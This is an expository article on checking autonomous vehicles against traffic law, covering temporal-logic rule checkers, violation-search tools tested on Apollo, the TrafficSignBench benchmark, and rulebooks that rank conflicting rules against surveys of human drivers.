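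A car that stops half a metre before the line for four seconds and then crosses complies with the rule. A car breaks the rule if it waits for only two seconds, or if it creeps up to the line at walking pace without stopping. A car that stops for five seconds but a metre and a half too early, sees that the road is clear and drives on also breaks the rule, although it endangers nobody.

The formula's operator O has no time limit, so on a long drive a proper stop at one junction would also count as a stop at the next, even if the car ran that stop sign. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each log covers a single junction. Anyone who applies the formula to a whole trip must first split the log by junction.

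For right-of-way rules, which involve a second vehicle, the same study gives each approach to a junction a number according to its sign. For traffic going straight on, a priority road counts 5, a road without a sign 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1. The vehicle with the higher number has priority. If the numbers are equal and there are no traffic lights, the vehicle coming from the right has priority. The other vehicle may enter the junction only if it does not endanger the one with priority, which the study defines with numerical thresholds. If it goes first, it must clear the area where the two paths cross at least one second before the vehicle with priority arrives. If it goes second, it must wait half a second after that vehicle has left. It must also not cause a vehicle less than 15 metres behind it to brake at 1 m/s² or more. The checker infers the cause of the braking from distance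 and deceleration alone, so it would also record a violation by the ego vehicle if the other driver braked for an unrelated reason.

### The margin of compliance

Signal temporal logic measures compliance with a number called robustness, the margin by which a car obeys or breaks a rule. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, it distinguishes a car that exceeds a limit of 50 km/h by 1 km/h from one that exceeds it by 40. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the log contains speeds of 46, 49 and 53 km/h. The margins are 4, 1 and −3. Because the rule must always hold, the margin for the whole drive is the smallest of these, −3. The minus sign means that the car broke the rule, and the 3 means that it was 3 km/h over the limit at its fastest.

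*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the general method for calculating the margin. "Always" and "and" take the smallest margin, "at some time" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. If a car must slow below 30 km/h at some point in a zone and its speeds there are 41, 33 and 28, the margins are −11, −3 and 2. The result is the largest, 2, so the car narrowly complied.

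Such a margin is useful for training as well as testing. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that yes-or-no compliance is too coarse for rules such as keeping up with the traffic flow, and they reward a learning agent according to its margin. They also describe a case in which the current margin is misleading. A car overtaking a long lorry complies with a no-overtaking rule until it reaches the sign, but by then it has no room to return to the right-hand lane. A planner that looks two seconds ahead detects the problem too late, so they train a network to estimate violations further in the future.

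The margin is a limited measure of how badly an agent drives. It records only the worst moment, so a car that exceeds the speed limit by 3 km/h for one second gets the same result as one that does so for ten minutes. When a rule combines several conditions, the calculation may also compare kilometres per hour with metres, and the smallest number then depends on the units unless someone rescales the values.

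Percentages can mislead too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) defines compliance with a rule as

100 × (1 − steps on which the agent breaks the rule / all steps of the drive).

If a rule applies on ten steps out of a thousand and the agent breaks it on all ten, its compliance score is 99%. Dividing by only the ten steps where the rule applied would give 0%. The score is sound for comparing two planners in the same scenes, as it is used there, but it doesn't measure how often an agent obeys a rule when the rule applies.

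### How human drivers fare

An agent's offences are easier to judge when human drivers are tested with the same checkers. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their motorway rules to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles. About 78% kept to the speed limit, 63% kept a safe distance, and only 37% obeyed every rule.

The safe-distance rule was lenient by human standards. The required gap is the follower's braking distance minus the leader's, plus the distance the follower covers before it reacts:

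gap = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v × t

Here v and w are the speeds of the follower and the leader, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a at 10 m/s², b at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds, a reaction time more realistic for a computer than for a person. For two cars at 108 km/h (30 m/s), the required gap is about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be 32 metres, and even more of the recorded drivers would have broken the rule.

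At two junctions in Germany, about 90% of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. This figure overstates compliance among drivers who faced a stop sign, because most vehicles never passed one and so obeyed the rule by default. About a tenth of all vehicles broke the rule and fewer than half faced a sign, so at least a fifth of those that faced one broke the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that some drivers rolled through slowly, while others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

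A planner that learns by imitating such drivers may also learn to speed and roll through stop signs. Almost two thirds of drivers fail, but this may be partly because the thresholds chosen for the checkers are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

### Searching for violations

An agent may pass a checker only because the test never put it in a difficult position. Law-based test generation addresses this by searching for scenes in which the agent breaks a given law. LawBreaker, built by Sun and colleagues, first works out the different ways to break each formula. For example, a driver can break a rule about yellow lights by rushing through when there was room to stop, or by hesitating on the line until the light is red. LawBreaker then runs a set of random scenes, calculates how close each came to each kind of violation, and recombines and alters the most promising ones. Researchers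 call this search fuzzing. A run has about 420 test drives.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, against 24 Chinese traffic rules in the LGSVL simulator. They found scenes in which Apollo broke 14 of the rules. Apollo also caused or suffered an accident in 173 of the test drives. It rushed yellow lights, drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and misjudged its distance while overtaking a turning bus. The newer version broke more rules than the older one, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a deep-learning model that made it drive more aggressively.

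LawBreaker's search found only a few more kinds of violation than purely random scenes did. Of the 82 kinds that the 24 rules allow, the search found between 16 and 25 on average in each scenario, and random scenes exposed between 15 and 24. The averages differed by one to five kinds, so Apollo's faults were apparently easy to find.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SLaFE, a newer tool that relies more on language models. One model reads a traffic law and describes where each participant is at the moment of the offence, what state they are in, and what the ego vehicle does wrong. A second model turns that description into settings for the simulator. SLaFE also searches for related offences together, such as running a yellow light and running a red one, which happen at the same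 stop line and differ only in the state of the signal.

SLaFE was tested on ten regulations drawn from Chinese and American law, and it made Apollo commit all ten types of violation, in an average of 5.1 minutes each. The best earlier tool, VioHawk, produced nine and took an average of 9.0 minutes, and the others produced at most three. These results measure how well the tools search for violations, not how often Apollo breaks the law in ordinary traffic, because the search keeps only the scenes that go wrong.

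Other researchers start from real accidents. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) takes 100 cases from a US database of crash investigations and uses a language model to rebuild them as simulated scenes from the written summaries and sketches. It then checks whether a system running the open-source driving software Autoware follows Californian traffic rules in those scenes. Such scenes are at least known to occur, but a sample of crashes is no more typical of everyday driving than scenes found by a search.

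### Vague words and different countries

Maierhofer and colleagues point out that legal texts are often vague because courts have to judge cases in which evidence is missing, and a precise rule would be hard to apply. They argue that autonomous cars can follow more exact rules because they record their surroundings. Someone still has to choose the numbers in those rules. For example, German law forbids drivers to pass on the right, but in congestion it lets them go slightly faster than the lane to their left. The checker defines "slightly" as less than 20 km/h faster, and "congestion" as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane doing no more than 10 km/h.

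Phrases such as "reasonable" or "with due care" are even harder because they concern the driver's judgement. China's Article 42 allows drivers to pass a flashing yellow light only "after confirming safety". A log records speeds and positions but not whether the driver confirmed safety, so Sun and colleagues substituted a condition on observable driving. They left out a few rules entirely, including one that requires drivers to obey ferry staff.

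Vagueness was still a smaller obstacle than the simulator's limits. Sun and colleagues could write 57 of the 60 relevant Chinese rules in their notation but could test only 24. The simulator lacked railway crossings, traffic lights with arrows, and a sensor to detect whether the car's doors were shut. They could test none of the twelve motorway rules.

Differences between countries affect the details more than the outline. For yellow lights, the German checker requires a car to stop only if it can do so before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s², which takes about 24 metres from 50 km/h. The Chinese article has no such condition. It allows vehicles that have already crossed the stop line to continue, and LawBreaker's version requires a car just short of the line to almost stop within three time steps, whatever its speed. If the light changes when a car at 50 km/h is two metres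 from the line, the German checker lets it continue, while LawBreaker's reports a violation. This disagreement comes partly from the laws and partly from how people formalised them.

Researchers have so far formalised traffic rules piecemeal. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) listed projects that each covered a small area, such as three German overtaking rules or the overtaking rules of Queensland.

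Language models may speed this up, but they make legal mistakes. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that the models often retrieve provisions irrelevant to the traffic situation or miss ones that apply. Tying the model's reasoning to a structured catalogue of situations improved the matching of Chinese laws to 5,897 recorded scenarios by 29.1%. It also improved the accuracy of the derived duties by 36.9% and of the prohibitions by 38.2%.

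The second of the four steps is probably the best safeguard against badly chosen thresholds, since a lawyer who cannot read a formula can still object to "three seconds" or "20 km/h". Researchers can also rerun a checker with several values. If the verdict on an agent changes when the required stop falls from three seconds to two, the dispute is about the threshold, and reporting the agent simply as a lawbreaker would be unfair.

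### Can temporal logic express a permission?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, raises a more basic objection. Linear temporal logic, the simplest of these notations, describes what happens over time, whereas a law describes what ought to happen or what may happen. The natural way to write "A is forbidden" is "A never happens". A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes "it is not the case that A never happens". This is equivalent to "A happens at some time", so a permission to do something becomes a statement that somebody does it.

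Governatori shows the damage with an invented privacy act, which has three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal data without a court order.
- Anyone who has collected it illegally can make amends by destroying it unread.
- Nobody may collect medical data unless they are permitted to collect personal data.

A firm without a court order collects personal and medical data, then destroys the personal data. Destroying it makes amends for collecting it, but the firm never had permission to collect personal data, so collecting the medical data was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori asked, including judges and law professors, agreed without hesitation. The formulas give the opposite result. In this notation, the firm had permission to collect personal data if "it collects personal data at some time" is true. The firm did collect personal data, so it counts as having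 had permission, which extends to the medical data, and a checker would find no violation.

Traffic checkers can make a closely related mistake by treating a permission as a duty, and LawBreaker contains an example. China's Article 38 states that at a green light "vehicles are allowed to pass", but LawBreaker's formula requires the ego vehicle to be moving at some time within the next two steps, provided that nobody with priority is in the way. A car that waits at a green light therefore breaks the rule, which is one of the 14 that Apollo violated. Sun and colleagues list such waiting under inefficient driving, but the article as they quote it does not forbid it.

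Governatori concedes that the argument refutes one formalisation but does not prove that temporal logic can never represent such norms. In the privacy case, one can write down the fact that creates the permission, "whoever collects medical data has a court order", instead of the permission itself. The firm violates that formula. Maierhofer and colleagues treat turning right on red in the same way. German law allows it after a stop where a green-arrow sign is present, so their rule forbids crossing on red unless the car is turning right at such a sign. The permission appears only as an exception to the prohibition, and no formula obliges anyone to turn.

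Governatori objects that in repairs of this kind a person has already done the legal reasoning, so the logic contributes nothing. That seems acceptable for a rule checker, which applies a rule to thousands of logs after a lawyer has settled what the rule means. The objection is stronger against an agent that must reason about the law itself, because a formula that is only true or false cannot represent an offence for which the driver has made amends. Simply changing the notation does not help either. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, note that early work on traffic law used deontic logic, which has separate symbols for obligation and permission. According to Governatori, the standard version of that logic produces the same paradox.

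### TrafficSignBench

LawBreaker and SLaFE each tested only Apollo, while *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) compares many planners on the same rules. It adds 34 traffic signs to the MetaDrive simulator, each with its own checker. Because some signs share a rule or only mark where one ends, there are 29 scenario types: six on priority, four on speed, eight on obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven on routing, such as one-way streets and prohibited turns.

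The rules come from the Russian traffic code, and the maps cover parts of Moscow. Smirnova and colleagues looked for signs with the same meaning in six other countries and found matches for 84% (France) to 100% (Turkey) of the 34 signs. The details can still differ, as they did for the two yellow-light rules, but the benchmark should be fairly easy to adapt to other countries.

In each scenario, obeying the law has a drawback or requires a decision. At a give-way sign, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the ego vehicle arrives. In the routing scenarios, two roads lead to the destination and the shorter one is illegal. Each scenario type has 100 maps, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and each map has ten variants with different traffic and starting speeds. There are 29,000 scenarios in total, 5,800 of them for testing.

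The main score is the share of drives in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Scoring obedience alone would reward a car that never moves, and if a car crashed halfway through a turn, it would be unclear whether it would have completed the turn legally.

Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners. Eight are standard planners with no explicit access to the sign rules. Another eight, the "experts", are the same planners with hand-written constraints that take effect wherever the target sign applies, such as hard braking before a stop line. For the last, they further trained PlanT 2.0, an imitation learner, on the experts' successful drives. The table shows some of the planners, and its last five columns give the percentage of drives in which the car both obeyed the sign rules and reached its destination.

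| Planner | Driving Score | Arrived (%) | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, best variant | 27.6 | 51.8 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 35.6 | 67.9 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 39.6 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 56.1 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
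| PlanT 2.0 with further training | 74.2 | 74.8 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
| CaRL expert | 80.9 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

The standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0% for lawful arrival. CaRL scored lowest, even though it had the highest Driving Score among them and arrived most often. Nobody had taught these planners most of the signs, and the routing scenarios lead them onto the illegal road, so the low scores don't mean that they disregard the law. The scores do show that being good at general driving does not make a planner obey signs.

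Further training on 36,828 expert drives raised PlanT 2.0's score from 5.9% to 72.3%, not far below the 80.0% of the best expert, which has privileged access to the rule. Smirnova and colleagues also gave the network an input for each sign and a memory for the sign currently in force, additions that enlarged the network by only 0.4%. The planner was tested on new maps but in the same 29 types of scenario used in training, so the result does not show how it would treat an unfamiliar sign.

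In most of its remaining failures, the agent obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the 5,800 test drives, while the agent violated the sign in 3.4%. In one type of routing scenario, it obeyed the sign every time but arrived lawfully in only 36% of drives, because it often crashed or left the road on the longer route. It had more difficulty obeying rules that involve other people, complying about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts.

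Smirnova and colleagues used a counterfactual test to check whether the planner had learned to follow signs or had only become a more careful driver. They reran the trained planner on 580 of the scenes, with every sign still present as an object but its meaning hidden. The share of lawful arrivals fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The drop was largest in obstacle scenarios, from 83.8% to 5.6%. In routing scenarios, obedience fell from 98.2% to 50.9%, close to what guessing between two roads would give. Compliance at pedestrian crossings stayed at 100%, presumably because the road markings and the pedestrians were still visible.

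The planner clearly uses the signs, but the drop may overstate how much it relies on them. The network was not trained on signs without a meaning, so some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar input. Obedience was also 96.6% in the full test but 90.3% in the smaller sample with the signs intact. That gap is too large for chance, which suggests that the two analyses counted obedience differently. The main result still holds because the shares of lawful arrivals are close in both.

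Smirnova and colleagues also checked whether familiar driving scores rank nine of the planners, the eight standard ones and the further-trained one, in the same order as lawful arrival does. The rank correlation with lawful arrival was −0.20 for the Driving Score and −0.23 for the share of drives that reached the destination, so neither can replace checking the rules. The correlation was much stronger for the collision rate, at −0.93, meaning that planners with fewer collisions tended to obey the rules and arrive more often. But five of the nine planners are variants of the same simple car-following formula, and the correlation disappears in the routing group (+0.07), where a car can break a rule without hitting anything, for example by driving the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

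Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge three limits of the benchmark. It covers only duties that a sign creates. Each scenario targets one rule, so the benchmark does not systematically test several rules at once. The planner also receives the signs as data, with their type and value already correct, whereas a real car has to recognise signs with its cameras, even when they are dirty or half-hidden.

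### From the simulator to the road

These studies do not show whether an agent that obeys the law in a simulator will also obey it on the road. Perfect information makes simulated compliance too high. TrafficSignBench supplies the signs, and Sun and colleagues gave Apollo the exact positions of the objects around it because its own perception software was unfinished. But the scenes are also deliberately difficult, which lowers compliance, since few real junctions have a convoy waiting for the car to arrive. A score of 72.3% therefore does not predict that a car would disobey or get lost at one sign in four on the road.

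The simulator can also cause violations. A delay in the connection between the simulator and the driving software may make a car brake late. Sun and colleagues repeated every violation at least three times to rule out flukes, but they accept that some may still be caused by the simulator.

A direct test would run the same checkers on simulated and real drives by the same software and compare how often each rule is broken. The checkers are ready for this, since Maierhofer and colleagues used theirs on recordings of real junctions and planned to try them in their autonomous test vehicle. LawBreaker, SLaFE and TrafficSignBench report only simulated drives.

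Some important traffic laws are also missing from the tests. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has halted with its lights flashing, because children may be crossing. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that looks up this law when it meets such a bus and has a language model advise the planner to stop. TrafficSignBench cannot test this behaviour because the duty to stop comes from the bus, not a sign. The 24 Chinese rules that Sun and colleagues tested do not include it, and the Driving Score penalises failing to give way to an emergency vehicle but not passing a stopped school bus.

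## How should a violation be judged when rules conflict?

Rule checkers report each violation separately, but a driver whose every option breaks a rule also needs a way to compare violations. Suppose an obstacle appears so close to a car that braking cannot prevent a collision. The car can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double solid line and hit nothing. Each manoeuvre breaks one rule, so the two are equal if violations are simply counted. If the car also fails to signal before it swerves, swerving breaks two rules and ranks as worse than the crash.

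Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* to explain the method they developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with violation metrics and an order of priority among them. Here the rule against collisions has priority over the rule against crossing the line, so swerving is the better choice.

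### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

Each rule r in a rulebook assigns every possible outcome x of a drive a number r(x), which is zero for full compliance and grows with the severity of the violation. The outcome includes the movements of all road users, not only the ego vehicle's. Almost any measure of severity is allowed, but some are more useful. If a speed rule assigns 1 to any car that exceeds 45 km/h, a car that must exceed the limit for a moment cannot lower its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a planner has to choose something even when every option is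 terrible.

The order of priority is a preorder. One rule may rank above another, two rules may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave their relation open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y under this condition:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Outcome x may break a rule more badly than outcome y only if x does better on a more important rule. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, outcomes are compared the way words are put in alphabetical order. The top rule determines the result unless the outcomes tie on it, in which case the next rule is used.

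Censi and colleagues apply this to a car whose lane is partly blocked. It has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a ends at the obstacle, b squeezes past it within the lane, c leaves the lane to give it more room, and d does the same by a longer path. In the table, 1 means a violation and 0 means compliance.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close to the obstacle | Length |
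|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. If lane keeping ranks above clearance from the obstacle, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, because b is the only unblocked trajectory that stays in the lane. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, because c and d both leave enough room and c is shorter. When Censi and colleagues gave the two rulebooks to the planner of nuTonomy's research car, the car stayed in its lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other. A test that marks a car down for leaving its lane here therefore depends on ranking lane keeping above clearance.

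### Leaving some priorities open

A rulebook can also leave lane keeping and clearance unranked. Then b is better than a, and c is better than d, but b is not comparable with either c or d. Path length cannot settle these comparisons because it ranks below both rules.

This openness is deliberate. An international rulebook could contain only the priorities every country accepts, and each country could add its own. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A manufacturer could therefore complete a national rulebook in these ways without reversing any strict preference set by the regulator.

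A drawback of an incomplete priority order is that an evaluator sometimes cannot reach a verdict. A planner still has to act, so an engineer will answer any morally important question the regulator leaves open. At nuTonomy, developers added priorities until they had a complete order.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) prevents such gaps by requiring that, for any two rules, one must rank above the other or they must rank equally. When rules rank equally, the evaluator must compare violations of different kinds. Xiao and colleagues scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1 and compare the worst score at each level. Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum instead. In one of their experiments, a car had to change lanes near a junction, and they added the penalty for changing lanes late to a penalty for turning sharply. Changing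 the weight of the second penalty changed the car's path.

### Strict priority or a weighted sum?

Many planners score each trajectory by a weighted sum of its rule violations and choose the one with the lowest total. This is easy to compute, but unless the weights are far apart, enough minor offences or discomfort can outweigh a collision, which cannot happen under a strict priority order.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, show that suitable weights can reproduce a strict hierarchy of rules that a car either keeps or breaks. For N rules, with number 1 the most important, the reward for keeping rule i is

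a^(N − i + 1), with a greater than 2.

With three rules and a = 2.01, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The first exceeds the sum of the other two, so a trajectory that follows only the top rule scores higher than one that follows only the two lower rules. A small extra term for the average margin of compliance ranks trajectories that follow the same rules. This method is faster than relaxing the rules in every possible combination, which may require solving 2^N optimisation problems for N rules, or 32,768 for 15 rules. Veer and colleagues' planner solves two problems however many rules there are, and can revise its plan seven to ten times a second.

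This hierarchy differs from a rulebook in how it treats the severity of a violation. Suppose one trajectory hits an obstacle at 5 km/h while crossing a solid line, and another hits it at 50 km/h without leaving the lane. Both break the collision rule, but only the second keeps the lane rule, so the hierarchy gives it the higher reward. A rulebook that measures the force of the impact ranks the gentler collision higher, regardless of the lane rule. The two methods agree only when the important rules are either fully kept or equally broken.

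### Grading the violation

The degree of a violation needs careful definition because a drive lasts many seconds and may involve several people. Sometimes one measurement is enough. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), an earlier version of Xiao and colleagues' work, gives a score of 1 metre to a car whose furthest reach into the neighbouring lane is one metre. The later version uses three metrics for each rule. The instantaneous metric grades the violation at one moment, the instance metric combines those grades over the whole drive for one pedestrian, vehicle or lane marking, and the total metric combines the results for all of them.

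For clearance from pedestrians, the required distance grows with speed. At each moment the violation is

((required distance − actual distance) / required distance at top speed)²,

or zero if the car keeps far enough away. The score for one pedestrian is the value at the worst moment. The total score is the square root of the average over all pedestrians in the scene.

Suppose the car should stay 2 metres from pedestrians at its current speed and 4 metres at top speed, but passes one at 1 metre. The instantaneous violation is (1/4)², or 0.0625. If there are no other pedestrians, the total is 0.25. If the car also passes a second pedestrian at a safe distance, the total drops to about 0.18, although the first pedestrian was in just as much danger. Scores for two trajectories in the same scene can still be compared, because the number of pedestrians is the same for both. Comparing the scores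 of drives on a busy street and an empty one would be misleading.

Xiao and colleagues also use their metrics to decide whether a drive passes a test. A drive that breaks a rule can still pass if no available trajectory would have done better. In one scene, a car had to slow down between a parked vehicle and a moving one, which broke a minimum-speed rule. Its violation score was 0.682, but the program found a trajectory with a score of 0.539 that broke no other rule, so the car failed. This test is fairer than demanding perfect compliance, but it is very strict about small differences. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for drives that are only slightly worse than the best alternative.

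The program also has advance information about where all the other road users will be. When Xiao and colleagues ran their own planner in a similar scene with a sensing range of 20 metres, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the planner with full information. A test that uses the full-information score as its standard would penalise the car for lacking information about what lay beyond its sensors' range.

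A rulebook can also lead to an absurd result because a rule is missing. In another scene, the program's best trajectory was to stop behind a parked vehicle and stay there. That broke only the lowest-priority rule, minimum speed, while driving round the vehicle would have broken the more important lane-keeping rule. No rule required the car to reach its destination. Xiao and colleagues propose adding one that ranks above the lane-keeping rule.

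Recent rulebooks are longer but still have gaps. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* lists 25 rules, but two of them, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that can never register a violation. Another rule checks whether the car stays within 2.4 metres of a recorded driver's path, which tests how closely the car matches that driver rather than whether it drives legally or safely.

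### Do people agree with the priorities?

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Prioritizing 200 rules pair by pair would take 19,900 decisions, but sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups would avoid most of them.

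Surveys of ordinary drivers can inform that debate. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios chosen to create conflicts between rules. The car broke at least one of 14 rules in about 96% of the drives, and an average of four per drive. They showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

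Experts wrote a rulebook for these 14 rules without seeing the answers. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the car's left against clearance on its right. On the other pairs, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time. A random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% after training on part of the data. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's answers also helped determine the crowd's preference.

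These averages mix easy and hard choices. Helou and colleagues also tested the rulebook with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it could not compare. When the annotators split 60 to 40 or closer, this combination agreed with the majority only 57.4% of the time, but that is only weak evidence against it because the majority was so slim. Its errors were more serious when over 90% of the annotators agreed, where it still disagreed with them in about one case in eight, roughly twice as often as the random forest did.

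One such pair of videos shows a problem with strict priority. In one video, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so even a slight intrusion counted as worse, but all 14 annotators preferred the intrusion. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from such data. That would fix this case but lose some of the simplicity that makes a strict order attractive.

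Other disagreements pointed to problems with individual rules. The annotators thought it overcautious to change lanes just to stay further from pedestrians on the pavement, which suggests that the required distance was too large. Their answers also showed that the rulebook had no rule about yielding to people on a crossing.

A worse flaw of learning the priorities entirely from such answers is that the result can favor hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle. In one pair of videos, the car hit a vehicle in one and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but the random forest and a simpler statistical model both selected hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook could not make that mistake because its top rule protects pedestrians. That guarantee seems to justify the rulebook's lower overall accuracy, especially since the survey was limited.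 It covered only sunny weather and had no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

### Overtaking a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied a more everyday conflict in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty and the passenger has an important meeting.

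Only one expert, the one with a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, arguing that following for a long time can make the cyclist nervous, frustrate the passenger and hold up traffic, which may itself be dangerous. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to the law as conditional. But the interviewers asked what the road users would do, not what they should do, so experts who gave no opinion on the latter cannot be counted as supporting overtaking.

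The experts also cast doubt on any fixed order of reasons. Some cited safety as a reason to stay behind, and others as a reason to overtake. A rulebook could allow for both views only if its safety metric covered the indirect risks of following as well as the direct risk of crossing the line.

A related study tries to put the competing interests into one score. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, start from the principle of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. They model three people: a policymaker who wants cars to obey the lane markings, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to feel safe. Each has a function that gives a trajectory T a mark between 0 and 1 for how well it respects that person's reason. The total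 is

score(T) = B × (w₁ × policymaker's mark + w₂ × driver's mark + w₃ × cyclist's mark).

The weights w add up to 1. The balance factor B equals 1 if the three weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring someone.

The simulated cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The large gap was favoured when the cyclist was given enough extra weight, and staying behind was favoured when the policymaker was. Small changes in the weights could change which option scored highest.

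With equal weights, the closest pass ranked first, which conflicts with the experts' insistence on safety. In a weighted sum, the driver's saved time can compensate for the cyclist's discomfort, whereas a rulebook could put the cyclist's safety first. The balance factor does not prevent this because it depends only on the weights. It multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number, so it cannot change which one ranks first. If a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.01, the ranking would be almost the same as with a weight of zero.

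The formulas for the marks also affect the result. The policymaker's mark falls exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per metre past the centre line, and the driver's falls at the same rate per second of excessive waiting. At any given moment, being one metre past the line therefore lowers the policymaker's mark to 0.82, the same mark the driver gives for one second of excessive waiting. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as all or nothing. An all-or-nothing function would give the illegal overtaking manoeuvres lower scores than the gradual one does.

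### Legal exceptions and legitimate violations

Sometimes the law resolves the conflict. A traffic code may forbid crossing a solid line but allow it for passing a stalled vehicle. One interviewed expert noted that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, which would cover the simulated cyclist at 5 km/h. Such exceptions should be part of the rule, as with the German exception for turning right on red at a green-arrow sign, so that the violation score is zero when they apply. If the rule omits the exception, a rulebook may still choose the same manoeuvre because reaching the destination has priority, but the log will record an offence that the driver did not commit.

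Legislators cannot foresee every case. Suryana and colleagues mention a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good. A strict priority order can justify this, but it can also justify too much, because it does not require the benefit to be in proportion to the offence. If reaching the destination ranks above lane keeping, even a tiny gain in progress excuses driving far into the opposite lane, as long as no higher-ranked rule is at stake.

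Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, add such a requirement to agents in a simulated town, most of them pedestrians. A language model controls each agent. Before deciding whether to break a rule, the model scores the legitimacy of doing so from 1 to 100 by asking three questions:

- Necessity: would obeying the rule cause real harm?
- Proportionality: is the violation as small as possible?
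- Lack of alternatives: is there no lawful way to achieve the same result?

If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent is instructed to follow the rule, no matter how great the benefit of breaking it or how many others are doing so.

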